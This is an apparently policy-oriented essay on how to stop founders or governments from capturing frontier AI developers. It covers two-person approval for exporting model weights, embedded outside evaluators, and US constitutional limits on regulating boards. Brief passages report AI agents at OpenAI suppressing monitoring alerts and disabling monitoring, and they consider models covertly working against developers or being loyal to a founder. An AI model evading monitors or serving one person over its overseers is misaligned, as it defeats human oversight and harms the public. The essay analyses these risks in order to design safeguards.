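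A similar law for AI could require executives to certify that nobody had copied a model, or used one without safeguards, except as the rules allow, and require an outside assessor to test that claim. This would take a new law. In 2024 a federal judge held that a related requirement for "internal accounting controls" did not cover cybersecurity at SolarWinds, a software company that had been hacked. Newly listed companies also get a grace period, so SpaceX and Anthropic will probably not have to file their first section 404 assessments until early 2028.

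Certification is an imperfect safeguard. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only about a third had admitted the weakness while the accounts were still wrong. Managers seem to report many failures only after someone else has found the damage. An assessor of AI controls should therefore test them directly, for example by trying to copy a model without authorisation.

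The US rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. No one may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to tell if the other does something wrong. Missile officers have to turn their keys together. But the rule restrains only the people who carry out a launch. The President can order one without anyone's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. A founder who can dismiss the second approver has much the same freedom as the President, so copying this rule would achieve little unless the approver is protected from dismissal.

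### What developers have implemented

OpenAI said in 2024 that access to stored weights required approval from several people. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave its systems. At one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. But the standard Anthropic was applying did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic was not claiming that these measures would stop a determined senior employee. Neither company appears to have said that an approver must be independent of the chief executive.

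In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to, but cannot veto METR's findings.

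Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, but Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had objected to such commercial ties in an open letter.

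On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have much less access than an employee. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved, and no assessor can read its internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

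Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December and acknowledges that the access is not "employee-like". Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, which gives the committee some information that managers have not edited.

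None of the four assessors' work is mainly about executives. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. This might reveal a secret loyalty to the chief executive, but "the developers' intentions" is an ambiguous standard if the chief executive ordered that loyalty. An evaluator looking for capture would also need to see who had used unrestricted models and who had approved that use.

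### What existing AI laws cover

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. But an unauthorised copy counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, and a founder may be able to authorise her own copy.

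The EU's code of practice is more detailed on security. Its signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and to monitor for copying to devices they do not manage. The code is vaguer about outsiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that the code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means.

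OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both, lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control as key risks, but not misuse by the company's own leaders. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may show whether general business law can fill some of the gap. But it would be harder to sue over a founder's secret copy of a model, whether for unfair business practices or public nuisance, before the copy harmed somebody.

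### The founder's private copy

Suppose the company has these controls when the founder with 55 per cent of the votes again orders her security team to put the newest model on her own servers. The engineers cannot export the weights without a second approval, and the system assigns the request to someone on the safety committee's staff, who refuses. The committee and an outside body can see the request and the refusal, so they know she tried to take the model.

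She could try to give herself an administrator's permissions, but that would need two approvals too. She could call the export a backup, but the approver should notice that her servers are not on the register of secure locations. Training a second model in secret would leave a large amount of computing power unexplained. She might do better to ask for unrestricted access within the secure system, citing a plausible research purpose. The approver might agree, and the committee would then depend on somebody reading the logs.

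Her voting control remains the main weakness. In a private Delaware company, a majority shareholder can usually replace directors by written consent, without a meeting. If the controls were only company policy, a new board could abolish them within days. A statute would prevent this if it required the controls and protected the committee's members. Even without a statute, an outside body with its own copy of the log would know what she had asked for just before she dismissed the board.

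### Cost, collusion and emergencies

Researchers will reasonably complain about delay. If staff made 50 requests a day to move or export weights and each took half an hour to check, the company would need about three full-time reviewers. If the review rule covered 5,000 fine-tuning runs a day, it would need more than 300. It therefore makes sense to let researchers fine-tune freely inside a secure, logged environment, and require a second person's approval when weights leave it or someone removes a safeguard. Forethought also argues that a control is easier for a leader to remove if it greatly reduces productivity.

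Collusion is harder to deal with. Involving several people did not prevent the fraud at WorldCom, where accountants made entries they knew were false because the finance chief wanted them. Internal auditors eventually found $3.8 billion of false entries by examining the books themselves. Approvers from different parts of an AI company would be harder to recruit into a scheme than subordinates, and an outside reader of the logs would be harder still. But a founder with enough loyal staff could defeat any control that operates only inside the company.

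In an emergency, waiting for a second person could make things worse. If attackers have broken into a server at night, one engineer should be able to shut a model down or move its weights to another registered location. The system could alert the committee at once and require a review the next day. This exception should never cover moving weights to an unregistered location or removing safeguards, because those steps rarely help to contain an attack and are what someone faking an emergency would want to do.

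### When AI agents do the work

These controls assume that the people who approve and carry out decisions can refuse. An AI agent working for the chief executive might use her permissions thousands of times a day, and two agents running on the same model do not provide the independent check that two people would. In the earlier calculation, requiring a second person's independent approval would cut the chance of improper approval from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. If two copies of a model always reached the same answer, the chance would stay at 5 per cent, and if the model were loyal to the founder, it would be close to 100 per cent.

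AI agents may also interfere with the records. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The same month, METR described a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents, in which two outside researchers found several new weaknesses. Logs therefore have to run on systems that neither agents nor the chief executive can change.

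Human reviewers cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, and AI reviewers are not yet a good substitute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or were overconfident.

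It seems more practical to reserve a few decisions for people. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person answer for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents follow. The log could then link each agent's actions to whoever gave the instruction. Forethought similarly wants human teams to keep control of separate stages of development even after AI can do all the work. A company that did this would lose some of the speed of automation, but it would still employ people who could refuse a founder's order.

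## Which government may regulate a company's board

California can probably make OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models from their own executives, but it probably cannot decide who sits on their boards. Both companies are based in San Francisco but chartered in Delaware, and under the internal affairs doctrine, the chartering state's law governs matters such as the choice of directors. Congress can override the doctrine, but a state that wants a safety committee on the board of a company chartered elsewhere has to find a way around it.

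### One company, one law

Suppose California required outside bodies to appoint a third of a developer's directors, while Texas required shareholders to elect them all. A company subject to both laws could not have a lawful board. Courts avoid this conflict by applying only the law of the state of incorporation. Investors then know how much power their votes carry when they buy shares, and directors know which standards they must meet. New York's highest court restated these reasons in a 2024 decision excerpted in Syfert's *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis*, adding that without this rule each state might judge the same board decision by its own public policy.

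The internal affairs doctrine does not cover the rights of outsiders, such as customers with contracts or people the company injures. For example, a company sued in California over a dangerous product cannot use its Delaware charter as a defence.

Lawyers disagree about whether the US Constitution requires the doctrine or whether it is only a custom that courts follow when choosing between two states' laws. A state legislature can override a custom by statute, and that state's courts will apply the statute, but it can't override a constitutional requirement. Two Supreme Court cases about takeovers give some support to the constitutional reading but don't settle the question.

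An Illinois law once let the secretary of state block takeover bids he considered unfair. As Open Casebook explains, it could apply to a company from another state if Illinois residents owned 10 per cent of the shares being sought. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Edgar v. Mite Corporation* (1982). A majority joined only parts of Justice White's opinion, including one stating that Illinois has no interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies chartered elsewhere. That statement is broad, but the decision did not strictly depend on it, because the Court also thought that a sale of shares to a bidder was not an internal affair.

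Five years later, in *CTS v. Dynamics*, the Court upheld an Indiana law that was in some ways harsher. A buyer whose stake passed 20 per cent of a company's votes could not vote the new shares unless the other shareholders agreed. But the law covered only companies chartered in Indiana. The Court reasoned that if each state regulates voting rights only in its own corporations, each corporation has one law to obey. Delaware could therefore probably limit founders' votes at Meta, and Texas could probably do the same at SpaceX.

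### California's law for companies chartered elsewhere

Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applies parts of the state's company law to some companies incorporated in other states. It covers a company if holders with California addresses have more than half of its voting securities and the percentages of its property, payroll and sales in California average more than 50 per cent. California's rules on matters such as electing and removing directors and approving mergers then replace those of the state where the company is incorporated.

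A developer with 60 per cent of its property, 75 per cent of its payroll and 20 per cent of its sales in California would meet the business test:

(60 + 75 + 20) / 3 = 52 per cent

If the company then built a large data centre in Texas that cut the California share of its property to 30 per cent, the average would fall to 42 per cent and Delaware's rules would apply again. The Delaware Supreme Court objected to this instability in *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005), because shareholders' rights could change from one year to the next.

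Examen, a Delaware company, had agreed to a merger. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, had about 13.5 per cent of the votes but 83 per cent of the preferred shares. Delaware law counted all the votes together, so VantagePoint could not stop the deal, but California law gave each class of shares its own vote, which would have let VantagePoint block it. Examen sued in Delaware on 3 March 2005, and VantagePoint sued in California five days later. The California court paused its case, the Delaware courts applied Delaware law, and the merger closed on 5 April.

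The Delaware Supreme Court held that both its own choice-of-law rules and the federal constitution required this result. It accepted that there might be exceptions in the "rarest situations", such as a conflict between the home state's law and national policy on commerce.

The ruling does not bind California's courts, and Delaware has a financial interest in the question because it earns a large part of its revenue from company charters. In 1982 a California appeals court applied section 2115 to a Utah company and found no constitutional problem, though another panel doubted that decision in 2003. Kirkland & Ellis' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005) warned that the status of section 2115 was not completely settled for private companies, and a California lawyer writing on JD Supra was not convinced that his state's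 courts would follow Delaware. California judges often treat section 2116 of the same code as having adopted the internal affairs doctrine, but Allen Matkins' *Court Applies Internal Affairs Doctrine Even Though Statute Refers Only To Directors* argues that this is only partly true.

Section 2115 would have little effect on frontier developers anyway. It exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, including Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. OpenAI is private, but one of its largest shareholders, Microsoft, is based in Washington State, so shareholders with California addresses may not have the necessary majority.

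### The board-diversity laws

California later passed two laws that more closely resembled a requirement to have a safety committee, because they set requirements for who sat on companies' boards. Both covered listed companies with head offices in California, wherever they were chartered.

| Law | Directors required | Rulings against it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 826 (2018) | At least one woman by the end of 2019, and up to three by the end of 2021, depending on the size of the board | State court, May 2022: breach of equal protection under California's constitution |
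| AB 979 (2020) | At least one person from listed racial, ethnic or LGBT groups by the end of 2021, and up to three by the end of 2022 | State court, April 2022: same ground. Federal court, May 2023: a racial quota that the Fourteenth Amendment and a civil-rights statute forbid |

Under AB 979, a company faced a fine of $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for each later one. A frontier developer could treat these fines as a minor expense.

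According to Wilson Sonsini's *Court Rules Against California's Mandated Board Diversity for Second Time*, the state defended SB 826 as a remedy for discrimination that also benefited taxpayers and the economy. Arnold & Porter (2022) report that the judge decided after a trial that the law treated qualified candidates differently by sex without furthering a compelling interest. In the AB 979 case, another state judge accepted that diverse boards might perform better but found that the state's "generic interest in healthy businesses" could not justify sorting people by race.

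In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber* (2023), the federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California needed even less analysis to hold AB 979 invalid on its face, because it reserved a fixed number of seats for certain racial groups. Cooley PubCo (2023) noted that California's appeals in both state cases were still pending. The California Court of Appeal had already refused to suspend the AB 979 judgment during the appeal, according to the National Law Review's *Court Of Appeal Declines To "Sit On" Board Diversity Judgment* (2022). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later put the federal cases on hold while the state ones continued, according to the Federalist Society's *Litigation Update*.

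None of these equal-protection rulings would apply to a law that bars a founder's employees and business partners from a safety committee, because such a law doesn't classify anyone by race or sex. A court would ask only whether the legislature had a rational reason for it, and preventing one person from misusing a dangerous model would easily qualify.

The challengers' second argument would apply to a safety committee. The laws applied "to the exclusion" of the home state's law, and the plaintiffs in the federal case argued that this violated the internal affairs doctrine, as Mondaq reported when they sued. The judge dismissed that claim at a hearing and let the others proceed. He did not explain why in his 2023 order, so the dismissal gives California little to rely on in a future case.

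California's best reply would be that a safety committee protects people outside the company, whereas section 2115 protected investors. The internal affairs doctrine has never prevented states from protecting outsiders. But the committee would take power from directors whom the shareholders elected, and a Delaware court would probably regard that as an internal affair whatever its purpose. Someone would certainly challenge the law in court. In *Meland v. Weber* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit allowed a shareholder of one covered company to challenge SB 826 because it pressed him to discriminate when he voted for directors. A founder who lost control of several board seats could show a more obvious injury.

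### Commerce between states

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and courts read the same clause as limiting what states can do when Congress has not acted. A developer could challenge a California board rule under this "dormant" Commerce Clause in two ways.

1. The rule controls decisions in other states, and the clause forbids that even if the rule treats local and outside companies alike.
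2. The rule burdens interstate commerce much more than it benefits California.

The Supreme Court rejected the first argument as a general principle in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. The pork producers did not claim that the law favoured Californian farmers, and the Court held that effects outside the state were not enough to invalidate it.

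Most of the justices in *Ross* kept the balancing test on which the second argument depends, although the producers lost under that test too. A state usually wins under a balancing test when it can point to a real local benefit. But if a state has no interest in the internal affairs of outside companies, as the Court said in the Illinois case, there is no state interest to weigh against the burden. The Court in *Ross* did not overrule the Illinois case, and observed that it might really be about the territorial limits of state power. *Ross* therefore gives California strong support for regulating how developers handle models sold in the state, but much less for regulating their boards.

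### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something can violate the First Amendment. Courts are more likely to uphold such a law when it requires the company to disclose plain facts about its business than when it requires the company to express an opinion or discuss a disputed subject.

Two California climate laws show where the boundary might be. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the required disclosures were factual and uncontroversial. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court later let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and on the financial risks of climate change.

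By analogy, a state should be able to require a developer to report how many copies of a model exist and who has used it without safeguards. A duty to publish an estimate of the chance that the model causes a catastrophe would be easier to challenge in court, since experts disagree about how to estimate it. A duty to publish a safety committee's reasons for refusing a release would fall between the two. The legislature could reduce the risk of a challenge by having the committee send its reasons to the regulator and publish only the decision.

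### Taking a founder's votes

A founder who lost her votes to a legal cap or a proxy holder would seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. She could easily show that her votes have value, because buyers pay extra for control. It would be harder to show that the government had taken her property rather than regulated it, because she would keep the shares, the dividends and the right to sell. Courts usually weigh how much value the owner lost, what she reasonably expected when she invested, and what kind of interference it was. The factor of reasonable expectations would help existing founders most, since they built their companies under rules that allowed extra votes.

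Congress has redistributed shareholder votes before. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 let the SEC reorganise companies that controlled electricity and gas suppliers, including on the ground that votes were unfairly distributed among investors. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this part of the act against objections under the Commerce Clause and the Fifth Amendment. A vote cap for a few AI companies would be a smaller intervention, though Congress had spent years investigating the utility companies' record of abuse.

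The Constitution also forbids states to impair contracts. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take over Dartmouth College by raising the number of trustees from 12 to 21 and letting the governor appoint the new ones. The Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that the college's charter was a contract that the state could not rewrite. States responded by reserving the right to change their company laws, and Delaware's code contains such a clause. Delaware would therefore face less legal risk than New Hampshire did if it imposed public-interest directors on its existing companies.

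### The federal effort against state AI laws

A federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it or that it expressly rules out. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by early December 2026. The main attempts to override state AI laws have come from the executive branch.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal efforts to override state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a federal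 scheme would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. EPIC, a privacy organisation, replied that the agency has no authority to displace state law.

EPIC is probably right that the executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself. A president can tell his lawyers to sue, but he needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to cancel a state law. Lawsuits can still have an effect before any judge rules. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026 while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

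Congress could settle the matter but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. A bipartisan House draft then proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as quoted by Keith.

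The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state requirement that boards have a safety committee does not obviously fall under any of these, although a duty to report incidents to that committee might. Lori Trahan's outline of a revised bill would instead set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and a state law that required a weak committee but no audits might be stricter than the federal law on one point and laxer on another.

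The midterm elections helped Trahan's version by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors' association also asked Congress on 22 November to preserve state authority, but would leave national and international risks to the federal government. Capture of a frontier developer is arguably such a risk.

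Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel Keith covered that companies need one approach they can follow in all 50 states. The industry's case for a single standard is stronger for boards than for most other AI rules, because a developer can vary its privacy notices by state but cannot have a different board for each one.

### Leaving the state

A state can regulate the boards of companies incorporated there without much constitutional risk, but those companies can reincorporate in another state. Since 2022, a Delaware company has been able to do so if its board proposes the move and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve it. If Meta's board proposed a move, Mark Zuckerberg would have enough votes to approve it alone. Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to approve a move, but the board would have to propose it first, and Anthropic's trust elects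 most of the directors.

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's roughly $56 billion Tesla pay package. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas within weeks, and Tesla followed in June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025, but neither company has returned. Dropbox and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved their incorporation from Delaware in 2025 to Nevada, which makes it hard to hold directors personally liable.

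About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are still Delaware companies, but the departures alarmed the state's legislature. In March 2025 it made deals with controlling shareholders easier to defend and narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect, usually to formal documents such as minutes. A shareholder who suspected that a founder had a private copy of a model would now have more trouble getting emails that could prove it. Texas responded in May with a law that wrote strong protection for directors' business decisions into statute and let companies require shareholders to own 3 per cent of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, as SpaceX does.

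If Delaware required safety committees, a developer whose founder disliked them could reincorporate in Nevada within months. Delaware could try to require a regulator's approval to leave, but the company would learn of the bill and leave before it took effect. The threat of leaving probably matters more than actual moves, since a legislature that depends on charter fees may never propose the rule.

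Moving its charter would not free a developer from the conduct rules of the states where it does business.

### Routes around the doctrine

| Route | Main legal weakness | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A state regulates the boards of its own companies | Few | Incorporate elsewhere |
| A state regulates conduct or sets conditions on sales | Federal pre-emption | Stop doing business in the state |
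| A state sets conditions on its own contracts | The conditions may become disguised regulation | Refuse the contracts |
| The SEC approves a new listing rule under present law | The agency may lack authority | Stay private |
| Congress requires a federal charter or licence | Few, if the statute is specific | Train the model abroad |

A state's most promising option is to regulate conduct. California could forbid anyone to move a frontier model's weights out of a secure system without a second approval. It could also require a licensed outside expert to approve a model before its developer releases it in the state, much as building laws require an engineer's signature. The expert would have some of a safety committee's power but no board seat, so the founder could not vote her out. But the company might still choose the expert, and the state would need to stop it from dismissing anyone who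 refused approval.

Courts might also accept sale conditions that concern how a company makes decisions. *Ross* allowed California to restrict pork sales based on how farmers in other states kept their pigs. A rule that no company may sell a model in California unless three outsiders sit on its board would be a hard case under that reasoning, because it would in effect regulate the board rather than sales. Casino law offers some support for such a rule, since Nevada regulators vet the directors and large shareholders of casino owners, including MGM Resorts, a Delaware corporation. But casinos are located in the state, which can ban them altogether, so courts may be less willing to accept a similar licence for a model that people use over the internet.

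A state has more freedom when it buys AI services than when it regulates them, because the dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict its purchasing in the same way. It could require its suppliers to have independent safety committees. The condition has to relate to the purchase, and courts have struck down purchasing rules that punished companies for unrelated behaviour. No single state spends enough on AI to make a reluctant founder give up control, although a group of large states might persuade an undecided developer.

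Listing rules apply to every company on an exchange, wherever it is incorporated. Bloomberg Government's *California Board Diversity Law Violates Federal Constitution* describes a Nasdaq rule, approved by the SEC in 2021, that generally required companies either to have at least one woman and one minority or LGBTQ director or to explain why they did not. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned the approval in December 2024 by nine votes to eight. The majority held that the rule had too little to do with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act, which it took to be mainly about fraud, manipulation and similar abuses. The court did not base its decision on equal protection, so a safety-committee rule under the same act could fail for the same reason, as the SEC's rule on shareholder votes did in 1990. AI safety would be harder to connect to honest securities markets than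 accounting was.

Congress can avoid this difficulty by legislating directly. It has regulated the boards of investment funds since 1940 and requires at least 40 per cent of their directors to be independent. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018, would go further by requiring every US company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to obtain a federal charter. Employees would elect at least 40 per cent of the directors, and directors would have to consider everyone the company affects. A federal office could revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law. Congress has chartered banks since 1791, so there is little doubt that it can create such corporations, but the bill has never passed. Using it to regulate a handful of AI developers would also change the governance of many hundreds of other companies.

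A federal licence to train the largest models would be more targeted. US law already ties some licences to ownership. Foreigners may not control the holder of a commercial nuclear reactor licence, and the regulator can refuse or revoke a broadcast station's licence if foreigners own more than 25 per cent of its parent company. Congress could make a training licence conditional on a safety committee, approved owners and a cap on any one person's votes. A developer could not escape these conditions by reincorporating from Delaware to Nevada, because they would apply wherever it was incorporated. It might escape them by training abroad, so the licence should also cover companies that sell such models in the United States.

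A federal licence is the route most likely to survive in court, provided that Congress lists the conditions in the statute. The SEC lost both of its cases because judges thought it was claiming powers that existing law did not give it. Congress should base the licence on computing power and security, not on what models say, because requiring a government licence to speak would invite a First Amendment challenge.

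Until Congress acts, conduct rules are the safest option for a state. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could still override them, because it would block new state requirements for outside audits and so might rule out the licensed expert. A rule that two people must approve every transfer of model weights would be more likely to survive, because it doesn't require an audit, a published report or a change to the board.

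## How governance checks could give the state control

A law that stops a founder from taking over an AI company usually gives someone outside the company a say in running it. If that person is a government official, the law may give the government a way to capture the company instead. A regulator who licenses frontier developers could remove a reckless chief executive, but could also threaten a careful one who refuses a president's request.

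### The argument and its limits

The worry rests on three claims:

1. A check needs someone with the power to appoint, approve or veto.
2. If officials hold that power, they can trade their approval for obedience.
3. A government that controls a frontier developer may be more dangerous than a founder who does.

If all three are true, a strong check on founders could leave the public worse off.

Some checks, such as a cap on any one holder's votes, apply automatically and need no gatekeeper. A judge who only has to count a founder's votes has little to bargain with. Gatekeepers are necessary where a rule requires judgment, for example about whether a buyer is honest or a model is safe. Trustees or employees can make some of these judgments, but only the state can license a company or order it to shut down a model.

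Whether state control is more dangerous than a founder's control depends on the government. A founder with a private model would still have to overcome the police and the army. A head of state already commands them, and could use AI systems to replace anyone who refused to obey. But voters can remove a president, unlike a founder with permanent control. State control therefore seems more dangerous mainly when it helps the people in office escape elections, courts and the legislature.

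That leaves the claim that officials trade approval for obedience, which has the most evidence behind it.

### Small shares in Chinese internet companies

The Chinese Communist Party endorsed "special management shares" for state media companies in 2013, and the government later applied the idea to private internet companies. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million, for 1 per cent of Weibo's main operating company in China. Weibo told its shareholders that the investor could appoint one of the operating company's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and fundraising. In 2021 another state-owned investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and an official from China's internet regulator joined the subsidiary's three-member board. The *Financial Times* reported a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

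Company filings document some of these rights, but there is little public evidence of how the state uses them. Outsiders do not know how often the directors have threatened a veto, or what the companies have done to avoid one. ByteDance says that Chinese law required the stake and that the stake does not affect the company's business abroad, including TikTok.

The state already had plenty of power over these companies before it bought shares in them. In 2018, three years before the state bought its stake in ByteDance, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder apologised publicly and promised to hire thousands more content reviewers. So the companies probably obeyed the state without the shares, but the shares may have made that obedience easier to maintain. A state-appointed director can see a plan before the company carries it out and object without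 issuing an order that outsiders would notice.

### Stakes and bargains in the United States

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Trump later said that Tan had come to see him wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion.

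The Intel stake gives the government little formal control. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Trump's leverage came from the unpaid grants and his public attack on Tan, both of which came before the government got its shares. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, although a federal statute forbids charging fees for licence applications.

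Something similar happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an executive order had created a voluntary scheme for giving federal agencies access to new models 30 days before release, and according to SOFX, the order prohibited mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

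The government feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards, but Just Security pointed out that it did not publish the order or its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that export law covered the models themselves.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

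These promises are all reasonable, but officials obtained them by withholding a permission that developers had not previously needed. The same method would work for a promise unrelated to security.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department concerned what a government may demand as a customer. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use the Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed in early 2026, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

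The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

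On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. The ruling lets the department stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

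Under the majority's reasoning, if a safety committee refused to let a developer remove safeguards at the government's request, the department might treat the refusal as a supply-chain risk. A statute that creates such committees should therefore forbid agencies from punishing a developer for following its committee's decision, but still let them buy from someone else.

Anthropic did not give in, so companies do not always obey under pressure. But Anthropic could survive losing one customer. It could hardly defy an agency if it needed that agency's licence to train any new model.

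### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

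The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will also examine how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents and how it could respond better under existing law. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers the group will have. Clayton expects the group to consider steps Congress might take.

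A president cannot give a task force power over private companies just by announcing it. Without a statute, the group cannot license developers, choose their directors or order them to shut down a model. But its members lead agencies that can investigate AI companies or influence which ones the government buys from, and the government already has other powers, such as the export controls it used in June. Better coordination would help officials deal with a real emergency, but also put pressure on one developer through several agencies at once.

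### Why an "independent" regulator may not be independent

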